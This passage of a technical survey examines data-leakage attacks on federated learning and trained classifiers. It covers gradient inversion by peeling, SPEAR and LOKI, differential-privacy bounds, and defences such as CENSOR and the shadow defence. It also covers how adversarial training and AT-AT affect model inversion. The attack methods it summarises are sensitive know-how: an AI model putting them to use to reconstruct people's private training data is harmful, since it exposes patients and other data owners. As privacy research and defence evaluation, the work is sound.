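Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, recover isolated examples first and then continue with the rest of the batch. Once the server has an example and its label, it can run the example through its own copy of the model to calculate its exact contribution to the gradient. Subtracting that contribution leaves the gradient of the other examples.

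Suppose Ann's picture alone activates the first neuron, Ann's and Ben's activate the second, and Ann's, Ben's and Cara's activate the third. A server that can only recover isolated examples gets only Ann's picture. If it then subtracts her picture's contribution, only Ben's remains at the second neuron, and subtracting his leaves only Cara's at the third. Geometrically, removing the examples at the corners of the batch's convex hull gives the remaining examples a hull with new corners, so the convex-hull limit no longer applies.

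Some erasure codes, which protect files against lost data, use the same principle. The sender transmits combinations of randomly chosen blocks of the file. When a block arrives on its own, the receiver removes it from every combination that includes it, which may leave other blocks on their own. With the right mix of combination sizes, the receiver can rebuild the file from slightly more combinations than there are blocks. This guarantee doesn't carry over fully to the attack, because the data determine which examples activate which neurons.

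In one batch of 256 images on a randomly initialised layer of 1,024 neurons, 17 images were isolated at the start. Peeling recovered those 17, then 18, 13, 10 and 3 more before it stalled. The total of 61 is 24% of the batch, compared with 7% for the isolated images alone. Peeling starts at neurons that few images activate. Those images tend to be unusual, such as very dark ones, so people with unusual data are at greater risk, as they are with GradInversion.

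The next table compares average leakage rates for a passive server and a layer of 1,000 neurons with the rates the bin formula predicts for an active server with 1,000 bins.

| Batch size | Bin formula | Peeling, ImageNet | Peeling, CIFAR-10 | Peeling, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 94% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 48.4% |
| 128 | 88% | 94.7% | 66.6% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 77% | 17.5% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| 512 | 60% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 0.1% |

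Peeling recovers more than bins would from small ImageNet batches, but the share it recovers drops sharply between batch sizes of 128 and 256, and the number of pictures recovered falls from about 121 to 45. A cascade tends either to keep going or to stall early, so small differences between batches can greatly change how much is recovered. This may be why the rate at 128 was 100% on CIFAR-100 but 67% on CIFAR-10, although both contain small colour photographs. The summary figure of 94% to 100% for batches of up to 128 is accurate for ImageNet but far too high for MNIST.

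Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also tested active versions, in which the server adjusts the biases to get a better mix of isolated and shared neurons. Without any data, the server recovered 98% of the images in ImageNet batches of 300. When it used one batch of similar data to set the biases, it recovered 99% of the images in CIFAR-10 batches of 350 and 47% in batches of 1,024, or about 480 images per batch.

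They compare their passive results with trap weights, which recover half of a batch of 100, and conclude that a passive server can now outperform earlier single-round active ones. That is true of trap weights, but the bin formula gives 91% recovery for a batch of 100 with 1,000 bins. Peeling's clearest advance is that it works without tampering.

### Knowing which recoveries are genuine

Unlike a researcher, an attacker can't compare reconstructions with the originals. A failed reconstruction of a photograph is often easy to spot, but a failed table row can look normal, because a mixture of patients aged 30 and 70 may look like a patient of 50. An attacker who recovers 10% of the records gains much less without knowing which 10% are right.

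Another reason peeling needs a reliable check is that subtracting a false example would corrupt every later step. The server runs each candidate through its copy of the model with each possible label and predicts the bias gradients at the neurons that produced the candidate. These match the observed gradients exactly when the candidate is a genuine example paired with its true label, so the check also reveals the label. A mixture shouldn't match with any label, because no single example produced the observed gradients.

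*SPEAR* can test a whole recovered batch by checking whether it reproduces the client's gradient, but it works only if the batch has no more examples than features, which is rarely true of tabular data. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check for such data. The earlier multi-round attack keeps halving every strip that contains data until the strips reach a preset width. It can detect when a strip is empty, but not whether an occupied strip holds one record or several. Two records closer together than the preset width therefore produce a false record, and the attack gives no warning.

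The new attack adds an algebraic test that detects when a strip holds exactly one record, so the server can stop dividing that strip. In a two-dimensional illustration with three records, this cut the number of rounds from six to four. The attack also recovers numerical targets exactly, such as the income a model is learning to predict. The server has to be active, but it needs to know only the range of each feature and doesn't change the architecture.

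### Limits and defences

The peeling results come from a setting that favours the attack. The network had two layers and began with a fully connected one, whereas most image networks begin with convolutions. In the passive tests its weights were random, and the client sent the gradient of a single step, without noise, in 64-bit arithmetic. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested no defences and leave federated averaging to future work. Noise would probably harm peeling especially, because errors in one recovery carry over into the next subtraction.

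*SPEAR* is less restricted. It can attack any fully connected layer next to a ReLU, and it still worked on trained networks. Multi-step updates don't reliably stop it either. It recovered 90% of batches of 20 after 50 passes over the data. *SPEAR++* recovered 92% of batches of 150 after 15 passes in mini-batches of 30, although less exact copies counted as successes in this test.

Raising the ratio of batch size to layer width works well against passive attacks. At a width of 1,000, raising the batch size from 65 to 150 took *SPEAR++* from complete success to complete failure, and doubling it from 128 to 256 cut peeling on ImageNet from 95% to 18%. But approximate separation can still work at these sizes. Neither paper measured how the larger batches would affect the model's accuracy. An active server that can insert layers can counter a larger batch by making those layers wider.

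*SPEAR* also withstood clipping, which only rescales each example's contribution. Noise about as large as a typical gradient entry lowered the PSNR of its reconstructions from 118 to about 29 decibels, roughly what gradient matching achieved without noise. The authors expect that enough noise to stop the attack would seriously impede training, but they didn't measure the loss of accuracy.

Against *LOKI*, noise stopped all leakage from a single client only at a standard deviation of 5, the highest level tested. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues expect that much noise would ruin the model. With secure aggregation, the clients' noise adds up, so 10,000 clients could reach the same total if each added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

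Clients can also make secure aggregation fail unless they all received the same model, which requires no extra communication. This would block the version of *LOKI* that sends each client different filters. The attack also works when every client gets the same model, but the leakage rate is slightly lower, the server needs a larger model, and it can no longer tell whose images it has recovered. Clients could instead inspect the model for tampering, but phones have little computing power for this, and a server can disguise the altered layers as part of an ordinary network.

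## Clipping and noise: how batch size enters a formal guarantee

Noise weakened many of the attacks described so far. Differential privacy calibrates the noise to limit what any attack can achieve. With larger batches, the required noise does less harm to each training step, but each person's data enter a larger share of the steps. These two effects roughly cancel over a whole training run. Noise much weaker than differential privacy requires is enough to defeat the attacks researchers have tested, but it gives almost no formal protection.

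### One step of private training

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the client:

1. draws a random batch, including each of its N examples with probability q, so that the expected batch size is B = qN
2. computes each example's gradient separately and shrinks any that is longer than a limit C to length C (clipping)
3. adds up the clipped gradients
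4. adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum
5. divides the result by B.

Two numbers, ε and δ, describe the guarantee. Suppose a client trains once with your photograph and once without it. Any outcome is at most e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other, apart from a small extra probability δ. e^ε is 2.7 for ε = 1, 55 for ε = 4 and about 22,000 for ε = 10. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* recommends an ε of about 1, and a δ no larger than one divided by the number of examples, to stop an attacker from telling whether an example was used.

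After the division by B, one example contributes at most C/B to the message, and the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of σC/B. The ratio of the first to the second is 1/σ at every batch size. With C = 1 and σ = 1, both are 0.1 at a batch size of 10 and 0.001 at 1,000. The average gradient, which the model learns from, stays about the same length, so its ratio to the noise is about 100 times higher in the larger batch. The larger batch therefore helps training without making any one example easier to pick out.

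### Two batch sizes at equal epochs

If the client's dataset stays the same size, a larger batch includes each example in a larger share of the steps. To add up the privacy loss over T steps, researchers use a formula or program called an accountant. A simple approximate one is

ε ≈ q √(T ln(1/δ)) / σ

The table applies the formula to 50,000 examples, 20 passes over the data and δ = 0.00001. It is a rough formula, so the ratios between the columns are more reliable than the values of ε.

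| | B = 250 | B = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling probability q | 0.5% | 8% |
| Steps in 20 passes | 4,000 | 250 |
| ε if σ = 1 | 1.07 | 4.29 |
| σ needed for ε = 1.07 | 1 | 4 |
| Noise in the averaged gradient at that σ | 0.004 C | 0.001 C |

With the same σ, making the batch 16 times as large quadruples ε. To restore the original guarantee, the client has to quadruple σ, but it then divides the noise by a batch size 16 times as large, so each step has a quarter of the noise. But training also takes a sixteenth as many steps, so the noise has fewer chances to average out. If the average gradient stays the same throughout, the ratio of total gradient to total noise over the 20 passes is the same for both batch sizes.

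Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, compared batch sizes at an equal number of steps instead. They proved that, as the number of steps grows, the required σ becomes proportional to q, so the added noise in the averaged gradient no longer depends on batch size. The remaining noise comes from which examples enter each batch, and it always shrinks as batches grow. Using a more exact accountant, they found that small batches do even worse when there are few steps. They conclude that sampling small batches saves computation but doesn't give a better model for the same privacy. *Not all noise is accounted equally* (2021) adds that the randomness of small batches disturbs training without lowering ε, and recommends large batches with a larger σ.

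### From ε to a leakage rate

Although ε is defined in terms of whether an example was used, it can also limit how much of the example's content an attacker recovers, which is what a leakage rate measures. The limit depends on κ, the chance that an attacker's best guess would be correct before seeing any message. If δ is zero, no attack can succeed with a probability above κe^ε. A four-digit number plate has a κ of 1 in 10,000, so the limit is about 0.5% for ε = 4. For ε = 10, the formula gives more than 100%, so it doesn't restrict the attacker's success rate.

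*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* derives a tighter limit directly from the noise. If the target example is in all T batches, the limit is

γ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a single message that contains the example, T is 1. The leakage rate R(B) therefore can't exceed Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + 1/σ) if κ is the same for every example. This limit doesn't depend on B. With κ = 1%, it is 9% for σ = 1 and 2% for σ = 4. It holds even for an active server that knows every other example in the batch, as long as the client does the clipping and adds the noise itself.

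Over a whole run, the guarantee also relies on the server not knowing which batches contain the target. In the comparison above, each example enters about 20 batches at either batch size. If the server learned which ones, the limit for an example with κ = 1% would be Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √20/σ). That is 98% for batches of 250 with σ = 1, but only 11% for batches of 4,000 with σ = 4. Although both settings have the same ε, the guarantee for small batches depends much more on keeping batch membership secret.

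*Counting on Dummies* (2026) points out that the standard analysis assumes the server never sees the batch size, because under random sampling the size depends on who was included. Räisä and colleagues therefore divide by the expected batch size, not the actual one. The analysis also has to allow for hardware limits, since a client has to cut any batch that exceeds its memory.

In federated learning, a server that sees each client's messages separately knows whose data they came from, so N is the number of examples on that client's device. For a phone with 600 examples and batches of 10, q = 1/60. A client that puts all its data into one batch gets no benefit from sampling, because q is 1.

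Two settings with the same ε can also leak different amounts. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* tests an attacker with a shortlist of ten equally likely candidates, so a random guess is correct 10% of the time. The attacker computes each candidate's gradient and picks the one that best matches the noisy messages. With 100 steps and ε = 4, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time at q = 1%, against a limit of 20%, and about 32% of the time at q = 99%, against a limit of 35%. Larger batches leaked more at the same ε. One likely reason is that ε reflects the rare runs that reveal the most. When q is small, runs vary more, so a typical run reveals less relative to those rare ones.

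Assuming that the attacker has a shortlist is a strong assumption. *From Mean to Extreme* (2024) instead derives limits on the expected and worst-case quality of reconstructions by an attacker who knows only general features of the data, such as how many numbers make up an image.

### The cocktail party attack under noise

Kariyappa and colleagues tested how much noise stops their attack, which separates the mixed representations in a gradient. They used batches of eight Tiny-ImageNet images and the network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons. They scaled the gradients to length 1 before adding noise, and set δ to 0.00001. Lower LPIPS scores mean more leakage.

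| Noise per entry | ε | LPIPS, gradient matching | LPIPS, cocktail party attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.182 | 0.0082 |
| 0.0001 | 6,056 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| 0.001 | 606.6 | 0.728 | 0.721 |
| 0.01 | 60.56 | 0.701 | 0.723 |

The undefended score for the cocktail party attack is probably a misprint. The paper's main results give 0.082 for the same network, dataset and batch size, while the score for gradient matching is 0.182 in both places. Either way, even the weakest noise badly degraded the reconstructions, and ten times as much noise stopped both attacks almost completely.

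None of these values of ε offers meaningful formal protection. Even at ε = 60.56, the factor e^ε is about 2 × 10²⁶. The attacks fail anyway because the network has about 3.2 million parameters, and small errors in so many entries add up. Noise of 0.0001 per entry has a total length of about 0.18, well below the gradient's length of 1. Noise of 0.001 per entry has a total length of about 1.8, which obscures the gradient for an attacker who has to work out every pixel from scratch.

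An attacker with a shortlist needs to measure the message in only a few directions. Even at the highest noise level, the noise in any one direction is 0.01, while one picture can contribute up to 1/8, or 0.125. A server that knew the other seven pictures could pick the eighth from a shortlist almost every time, unless the candidates had very similar gradients. The noise therefore doesn't protect people whose data the server can nearly guess, though it does protect those whose data the server knows nothing about.

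*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* found a similar gap. An attack that searched for the image without a shortlist began to work well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10, even though the attacker knew all the other training examples and saw the gradient from every step.

The reported values of ε closely match the standard formula for a single message, √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (B × noise), with B = 8. In this formula, one example's influence is 1/B, which is correct if Kariyappa and colleagues scaled each example's gradient separately. If they scaled only the average, one example could have more influence and the true ε would be higher.

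Under the same formula, if the noise in the average stays at 0.01 as the batch grows, ε for one message would fall from 60.56 at a batch size of 8 to about 0.47 at 1,024. Large batches can therefore give a single message a strong guarantee without adding more noise to the average, although the privacy loss still adds up over training. Kariyappa and colleagues tested noise only at a batch size of 8 and didn't measure how it affected the model's accuracy.

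### The cost in accuracy

Strong privacy guarantees can greatly reduce accuracy. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* reports CIFAR-10 accuracy of 61.88% at ε = 1, 89.09% at ε = 10 and 91.27% at ε = 100, compared with 93.91% without privacy. These results come from training only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, which is much easier than training a whole network privately.

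Two 2025 studies of federated learning found that adding noise made models perform much worse. Luo and colleagues trained a model to recognise spoken commands, and its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 53.5% with Gaussian noise and to 51.0% with Laplace noise. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* (Jiang, Ma and Yang, 2025) measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. It fell from 0.978 to 0.860 on chest X-rays and from 0.870 to 0.798 on photographs of the retina. Both studies call this baseline "differential privacy", but Luo and colleagues chose the noise by its scale, and Jiang and colleagues list no ε alongside their results. The figures therefore show how much noise can reduce performance, but not how much performance is lost for a particular privacy guarantee.

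### Defences that shape the noise

Several newer defences are designed to avoid this drawback by distorting more selectively. None of the three in the table offers a differential privacy guarantee. The datasets and attacks differ between rows, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Performance without and with it | LPIPS without and with it | Batch size attacked | Attacks adapted to it |
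|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENSOR | About 86% and 86%, CIFAR-10 | 0.558 and 0.761, ImageNet | 4 | Averaging failed, but attacking later epochs worked |
| SVDefense | 78.0% and 79.9%, spoken commands | 0.431 and 0.700, ImageNet | 16 | A trained inverter had mixed results |
| Shadow defence | F1 of 0.978 and 0.967, chest X-rays | 0.385 and 0.642, chest X-rays | 1, 4 and 8, averaged | None |

With *CENSOR*, the client generates 20 random updates, makes each one perpendicular to the true gradient in every layer, and sends the one that lowers its loss the most. A small step perpendicular to the gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged, so these updates improve the model only slightly. The 86% accuracy was measured with batches of 64, much larger than those in the leakage tests. Luo and colleagues found that using CENSOR throughout training, instead of only in the first few epochs, lowered accuracy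 by 8% to 18%, depending on the task.

The published algorithm can also let the client send the true gradient unprotected. It starts with that gradient as the update to send, and replaces it only if one of the 20 alternatives lowers the loss. This may partly explain why Jiang and colleagues found that CENSOR barely changed leakage on chest X-rays, with an LPIPS of 0.381 compared with 0.385 for no defence, even though it cut F1 to 0.810.

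In the designers' tests of CENSOR, averaging over many random updates didn't help the attacker, unlike the attack on later epochs described earlier. The exact right angle between the message and the client's gradient could also reveal the client's data. With a batch of one, a server with a shortlist of candidates could compute each candidate's gradient and look for the one perpendicular to the message in every layer.

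*SVDefense*, which sends only the largest components of each layer's gradient, has the best reported balance of accuracy and leakage at a batch size of 16. Its LPIPS was 0.700, compared with 0.618 for Gaussian noise in the same test. But SVDefense also changes how the server weights the clients' updates, which may be why its accuracy is higher than the undefended model's. A fair comparison of accuracy would give the undefended model the same weighting. The paper's theorem shows that the defense raises an upper limit on the attacker's error, which doesn't prove that the error itself rises.

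Luo and colleagues also trained a network to invert gradients protected by SVDefense, using data similar to the client's. On CIFAR-10, the network's reconstructions had smaller pixel errors than those of the ordinary attack, but a worse LPIPS score (0.652 versus 0.587). They consider such an attacker unrealistic because private data are hard to imitate. This argument is less convincing for data such as chest X-rays, which are available in large public collections.

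The shadow defence adds noise to the images before training on them. Each client uses an image generator to reconstruct its images as an attacker would, adds more noise where the reconstruction is closest to the original, and then reduces the noise in the areas that matter most for the diagnosis. This placement seems to help. Strong noise spread evenly over the images lowered F1 to 0.867, and weaker noise gave an F1 of 0.953 but an LPIPS of only 0.529. Jiang and colleagues report a huge drop in the defence's performance on photographs of faces.

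The shadow defence was tested against four published attacks, none of them designed to defeat it. On chest X-rays, the attack that uses no image generator gave an LPIPS of 0.710 against both the shadow defence and ordinary gradient noise, so the shadow defence's advantage there was in F1. Because the client sends the exact gradient of the noisy images, a successful attack would recover the noisy images. The server could then try to remove the noise with a program trained on similar scans.

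## Adversarial training and leakage

Adversarial training makes a model withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause wrong answers. It also affects privacy. When clients train this way, a server that receives only their averaged gradient can recover more of their representations and turn them into more recognisable images. Attacks on finished models give less consistent results, partly because the measured leakage depends heavily on how researchers tune the attack and which classifier they use to evaluate the reconstructions.

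In ordinary training, a client adjusts the model to lower the loss L on each image x with label y. In adversarial training, the client first searches for the small change δ that raises the loss the most, then lowers the loss on the altered image:

minimise E[ max L(x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ η

The parameter η limits the size of the perturbation. The client keeps the correct label, so the model learns to predict it despite the perturbation.

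### The gradient row for one label

In *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, Zhang, Chen and Li (2022) attack the last layer's gradient, which Sun and colleagues used to recover the average representation of each class. If no label repeats within the batch, each average is the representation of a single image.

Let r be an image's representation at the input to the last layer. The score for class k is a_k = w_k · r, where w_k is that class's row of weights, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_k. For an image with label y, the loss is

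L = −log p_y = −a_y + log Σ e^(a_k)

Its derivative with respect to a_k is the error signal described earlier: p_k, minus 1 if k is the true label. One image therefore contributes −(1 − p_y) r to the row for its own label and p_k r to every other row. Averaged over a batch, the row for image i's label is

(1/B) [ −(1 − pᵢ) rᵢ + Σ qⱼ rⱼ ]

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives image i's true label, and qⱼ is the probability that it gives the same label for another image j. If the qⱼ are small, the row is nearly a multiple of rᵢ, and the server can use it as an estimate of rᵢ up to scale.

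The server also has to identify the labels in the batch. Representations have no negative entries after a ReLU, so only the rows for labels in the batch can contain negative numbers. The server picks the B rows with the lowest entries.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the estimate with two adversarial images and five classes. The network gives the first image's true class a probability of only 0.3 for the first image and 0.2 for the second. Leaving out the factor 1/B, the row is −0.7 r₁ + 0.2 r₂. If r₁ and r₂ are perpendicular and equally long, the row has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with r₁ after the server reverses the sign. If the network instead gave the first image's class 0.9, with the second image unchanged, the row would be −0.1 r₁ + 0.2 r₂. It would then contain more of the wrong image than the right one, and the similarity would drop to 0.45.

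The client makes adversarial examples by raising the loss, which keeps pᵢ low. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the approximation tighter. But an image's probabilities add up to 1, so lowering the probability of its own class raises the total for the other classes, and some of that increase adds to the image's weight in other images' rows. Suppose a batch of 256 images has no repeated labels, there are 1,000 classes, and each image spreads its remaining probability evenly over the 999 wrong ones. If every image has p = 0.3, each has a weight of 0.7 in its own row, and the other 255 images have a combined weight of 0.18 there. If every image has p = 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and 0.026. The ratio is 3.9 in both cases, so lowering p equally for every image does not help the server.

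With adversarial training, the server gains on images that the network would otherwise classify with near certainty. An image with p = 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01 in its own row. If the other images have an average p of 0.75, their combined weight in that row is 0.064, which obscures the image. Adversarial training probably helps the server mainly by leaving fewer images outweighed in this way.

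The ratio falls as the batch size B grows. When every image has the same p, it is 999/(B − 1), which is 143 at a batch size of 8, 16 at 64 and 3.9 at 256. Larger batches contaminate the rows more, but the contamination grows slowly when there are many classes.

### Restored representations at a batch size of 256

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on pretrained ImageNet models. They drew 5,000 validation images, five from each of the 1,000 classes, and placed each image in five random batches. For each image, they kept only the attack's best result, which represents the client's worst case.

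At a batch size of 256, the attack restored about 3,500 of the 5,000 representations almost perfectly (cosine similarity close to 1) on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, compared with fewer than 1,000 on an ordinary ResNet-18. The attack worked better with smaller batches.

These shares, about 70% and under 20%, aren't estimates of R(256), because each image was tried in five batches. Each image in the 70% succeeded in one to five of them, so the rate for a single batch is between 14% and 70%. If success were independent across batches, the single-batch rates would be about 21% for the adversarially trained model and 4% or less for the ordinary one. Both models went through the same procedure, so the direction of the difference is convincing, but its size for a single message is uncertain.

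The attack also assumes that no label repeats within a batch. If the classes are equally common, a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 classes practically always contains repeats. Zhang and colleagues use these same numbers as an example of when the assumption is reasonable, because the batch is much smaller than the number of classes. The chance that a given image shares its label with no other image in the batch is (999/1000)^255, or 77%, which is the bin formula with classes in place of bins. The server would get a blend for the other 23%.

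With ResNet-18, average restoration improved as the perturbation limit used in training rose. Among adversarially trained models at a batch size of 256, the number of almost perfect restorations also varied by architecture, from at least 1,000 on a wide ResNet-50 to 4,000 on VGG-16. Networks with lower accuracy on clean images generally leaked more. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these networks resist adversarial examples less well, which leaves pᵢ lower.

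An adversarially trained model has different weights from an ordinarily trained one, and its clients also feed it altered images, so comparing the two models' leakage mixes both effects. Running clean images through the adversarially trained model would show how much each contributes.

### Why robust features are easier to invert

The server then uses feature inversion to turn each restored representation into a picture. Zhang and colleagues ran 5,000 steps from each of five random starts and kept the result with the lowest loss. With adversarially trained models, many of the pictures clearly showed the object, and some included details such as the branches around a bird. With ordinary models, the search produced patterns that revealed almost nothing.

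The reconstructions from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at a batch size of 256 had an average LPIPS of 0.442, which Zhang and colleagues compare with 0.484 for GradInversion at a batch size of 8. GradInversion had the advantage of using the private batch's normalisation statistics, but it attacked an ordinary model and its score wasn't taken from the best of five batches. Neither score indicates a close copy. Adversarial training isn't necessary for scores in this range, since the cocktail party attack later scored 0.495 on VGG-16, also at a batch size of 256.

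An experiment in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) helps explain the difference. It adjusts the pixels of one photograph to make its representation match that of a second photograph. The result looks like the second photograph if the network was adversarially trained. With an ordinary network, it often still looks like the first, even though its representation has moved towards the second one's. Small, meaningless pixel changes can move an ordinary network's representation a long way, so the adjustments can match the second photograph's representation without reproducing the photograph itself. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to many of these changes.

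The advantage extends beyond attacks that search pixel by pixel. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) trains a separate network to produce images from the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. These images keep the colours and edges of the originals much better when AlexNet is adversarially trained.

Robust representations are easier to invert, even though one might expect a robust model to ignore more of the detail in its input. *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (2020) explains this by distinguishing the information in a representation from the information the classifier can use. A representation can preserve nearly everything about the picture while making much of it inaccessible to the classifier. An attacker who inverts the representation isn't limited to what the classifier can use.

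The architectures that leaked most from the gradient didn't produce the clearest pictures when inverted. ResNet-18 and VGG-16 gave distorted pictures more often than the more accurate ResNet-50, wide ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because larger networks learn more meaningful features. The number of restored representations therefore doesn't show which architecture exposes the most recognisable pictures.

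### Attacks on a trained model

Much of the research on adversarial training and privacy is about model inversion, in which the attacker usually has a finished model's weights but receives no gradients or activations from a client. Because no batch is shared, the results can't be plotted on a curve of R(B). The attacker typically tries to produce an image that represents a class, such as a person's face, rather than copy one private example.

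*Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) compares two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers with an adversarially trained one. Its simplest attack starts with a plain grey image and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's score for one class. The ordinary wide ResNet classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, long before it looked like one. The adversarially trained version took 1,136 steps, and the result looked like a bird.

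A second attack, which built the image up from coarse to fine detail, produced better pictures from the ordinary models but made little difference on the adversarially trained one. A third attack used an image generator. Against the ordinary models, it fooled the classifier with slight noise, and its pictures mostly reflected the generator's training images.

Mejia and colleagues measured leakage as the pixel distance from each reconstruction to a similar training image. The average distance was 82.4 for the adversarially trained network, compared with 97.1 for the ordinary wide ResNet and 132.5 for an ordinary VGG-16. Adversarial training also lowered validation accuracy from 84.9% to 78.5% on the wide ResNet.

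The distances are weak evidence that the attack recovered particular training images. Each model's own features determined which image counted as "most similar", and there was no comparison with images outside the training set. A generic image of a bird is close to some bird image in any large collection. The adversarially trained model was also trained for twice as many epochs and fitted its training data more closely, with 99.7% accuracy against 95.7%. Mejia and colleagues call for measurements that distinguish recovering one example from recovering general trends.

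### Non-robust features and AT-AT

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, do the opposite of adversarial training and deliberately make models fragile. They argue that a model resists inversion when it relies on non-robust features. These are patterns that help identify a class, but people can't see them and small perturbations easily disrupt them. Reconstructing them doesn't produce a recognisable face.

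Most of the experiments use classifiers trained to recognise celebrities. The Plug-and-Play Attack (PPA) adjusts the input to a pretrained face generator until the target classifier labels the generated face as a chosen person. The leakage score is the share of generated faces that a separate classifier, the evaluator, also labels as that person.

Several earlier defences aim to make the model depend less on its training images. Torp and colleagues found that effective ones didn't reduce the usual measure of this dependence. When they retuned one such defence, BiDO, so that the measure fell at three of four layers, leakage rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.

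They also trained a model on images with 97.8% of the pixels deleted. The attack still scored 59.2%, only slightly less than the 63.4% for an undefended model of about the same accuracy. Deleting most of the pixels therefore doesn't protect a face, but the deleted pixels were largely predictable from those that remained. About 1,100 pixels were left, as many as in a 33-by-33 picture, and the face generator can fill in much of the rest.

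In a third test, they shuffled the labels so that the model could fit its training set only by memorising it. The model reached 99.6% accuracy on that set, but the attack failed. The attack looks for the typical face of a label, and each label now covered photographs of many people, so there was no single face to find. A different attack might still have extracted individual photographs.

The most direct test of their theory is anti-adversarial training (AT-AT), which reverses the usual lesson. For a photograph of Ann, the training program picks another person at random, say Ben, and finds an imperceptible change that pushes the model towards answering "Ben". It then trains the model to answer "Ann" for the original photograph and "Ben" for the altered one. The objective is

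minimise E[ L(x, y) + λ min L(x + δ, y′) ]

where y′ is the wrong label and λ sets how much the added term counts. The model can lower that term only by relying on the imperceptible change. Training against a simulated inverter is a more direct way to resist inversion, whereas AT-AT never runs an inversion attack during training.

Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 models on the FaceScrub face dataset, using AT-AT with λ = 0.04 for a randomly chosen half. Average leakage was 84% for the ordinary models and 6.5% for the AT-AT models. Because the models were assigned randomly, the extra term very likely caused the difference. Changes in the features may not fully explain it, though, because AT-AT also changes the gradients that the attack follows.

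The next table compares AT-AT with earlier defences on the same architecture and dataset. The last two columns give accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by up to the stated amount, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness.

| Training | Accuracy | Leakage | Accuracy, changes up to 0.0005 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 96.0% |
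| BiDO | 92.8% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 92.3% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 19.0% | 0% | 86.7% |
| AT-AT | 93.9% | 5.8% | 0% | 11.9% |

AT-AT lowers ordinary accuracy by about two percentage points, less than BiDO or TL-DMI, but it almost destroys robustness. A perturbation of 0.00001 is about one four-hundredth of a brightness level in an ordinary image file, so saving the picture in that format would erase it, and an attacker would need larger perturbations in practice. At the usual test size, 0.031, the undefended model's accuracy is also 0%, so the practical loss is smaller than it appears in the last column. Still, anyone who needs adversarial robustness can't use AT-AT.

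AT-AT's protection also varies with the attack. On a DenseNet-169 trained on CelebA, PPA scored 8.6% against AT-AT, but an attack that also adjusts the generator's intermediate layers scored 38.9%. This second attack scored 82.0% on the undefended model.

Across 18 models, either undefended or trained with BiDO, MID or TL-DMI, a regression on ordinary and adversarial accuracy explained about 95% of the variation in leakage. As Torp and colleagues expected, the relationship didn't hold for defences that work by disrupting the attack's gradients.

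### Stronger attacks and a second evaluator

The same research group soon questioned that exception. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) suspected that the attack had missed information that was still there. They replaced PPA's loss function with two alternatives and multiplied its learning rate by ten, leaving the generator and the target models unchanged.

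On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, the strongest version of the attack raised measured leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for every model except the one trained with AT-AT. The largest increase was for NegLS, a defence that makes the model overconfident and so weakens the gradients that PPA uses. Its designers had tested a higher learning rate and a different loss separately, but not together. Leakage under another defence, Trap-MID, rose from 40.1% to 87.3%, more than the undefended model leaked under the original attack.

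Smith and colleagues also rescored the pictures with an adversarially trained evaluator. The first two results columns below judge exactly the same reconstructions.

| Target model | Original attack, standard evaluator | Original attack, robust evaluator | Strongest attack, standard evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 84.2% |
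| Adversarial training, limit 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 6.9% | 69.2% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 4.2% | 5.8% |

Whether adversarial training appears to reduce leakage depends on the evaluator. With the standard evaluator, it seems to protect privacy, and stronger training seems to protect it more, but with the robust evaluator, both adversarially trained models leak about twice as much as the undefended one.

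It isn't clear which evaluator is closer to the truth, and Smith and colleagues treat neither as definitive. The standard one identifies people in real photographs correctly 96.9% of the time and the robust one 93.3%, but each may be biased towards pictures from models that rely on the same kinds of features as it does.

They also used FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to measure how far the reconstructions were from real photographs. Under the strongest attacks, the distance was 0.712 for the undefended model, and 0.758 and 0.829 for the two adversarially trained ones. The undefended model's reconstructions were therefore the closest, which matches the standard evaluator's result, though FaceNet may share that evaluator's biases. Asking people to identify the faces, as Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues did for reconstructed objects, would be a better way to settle the disagreement.

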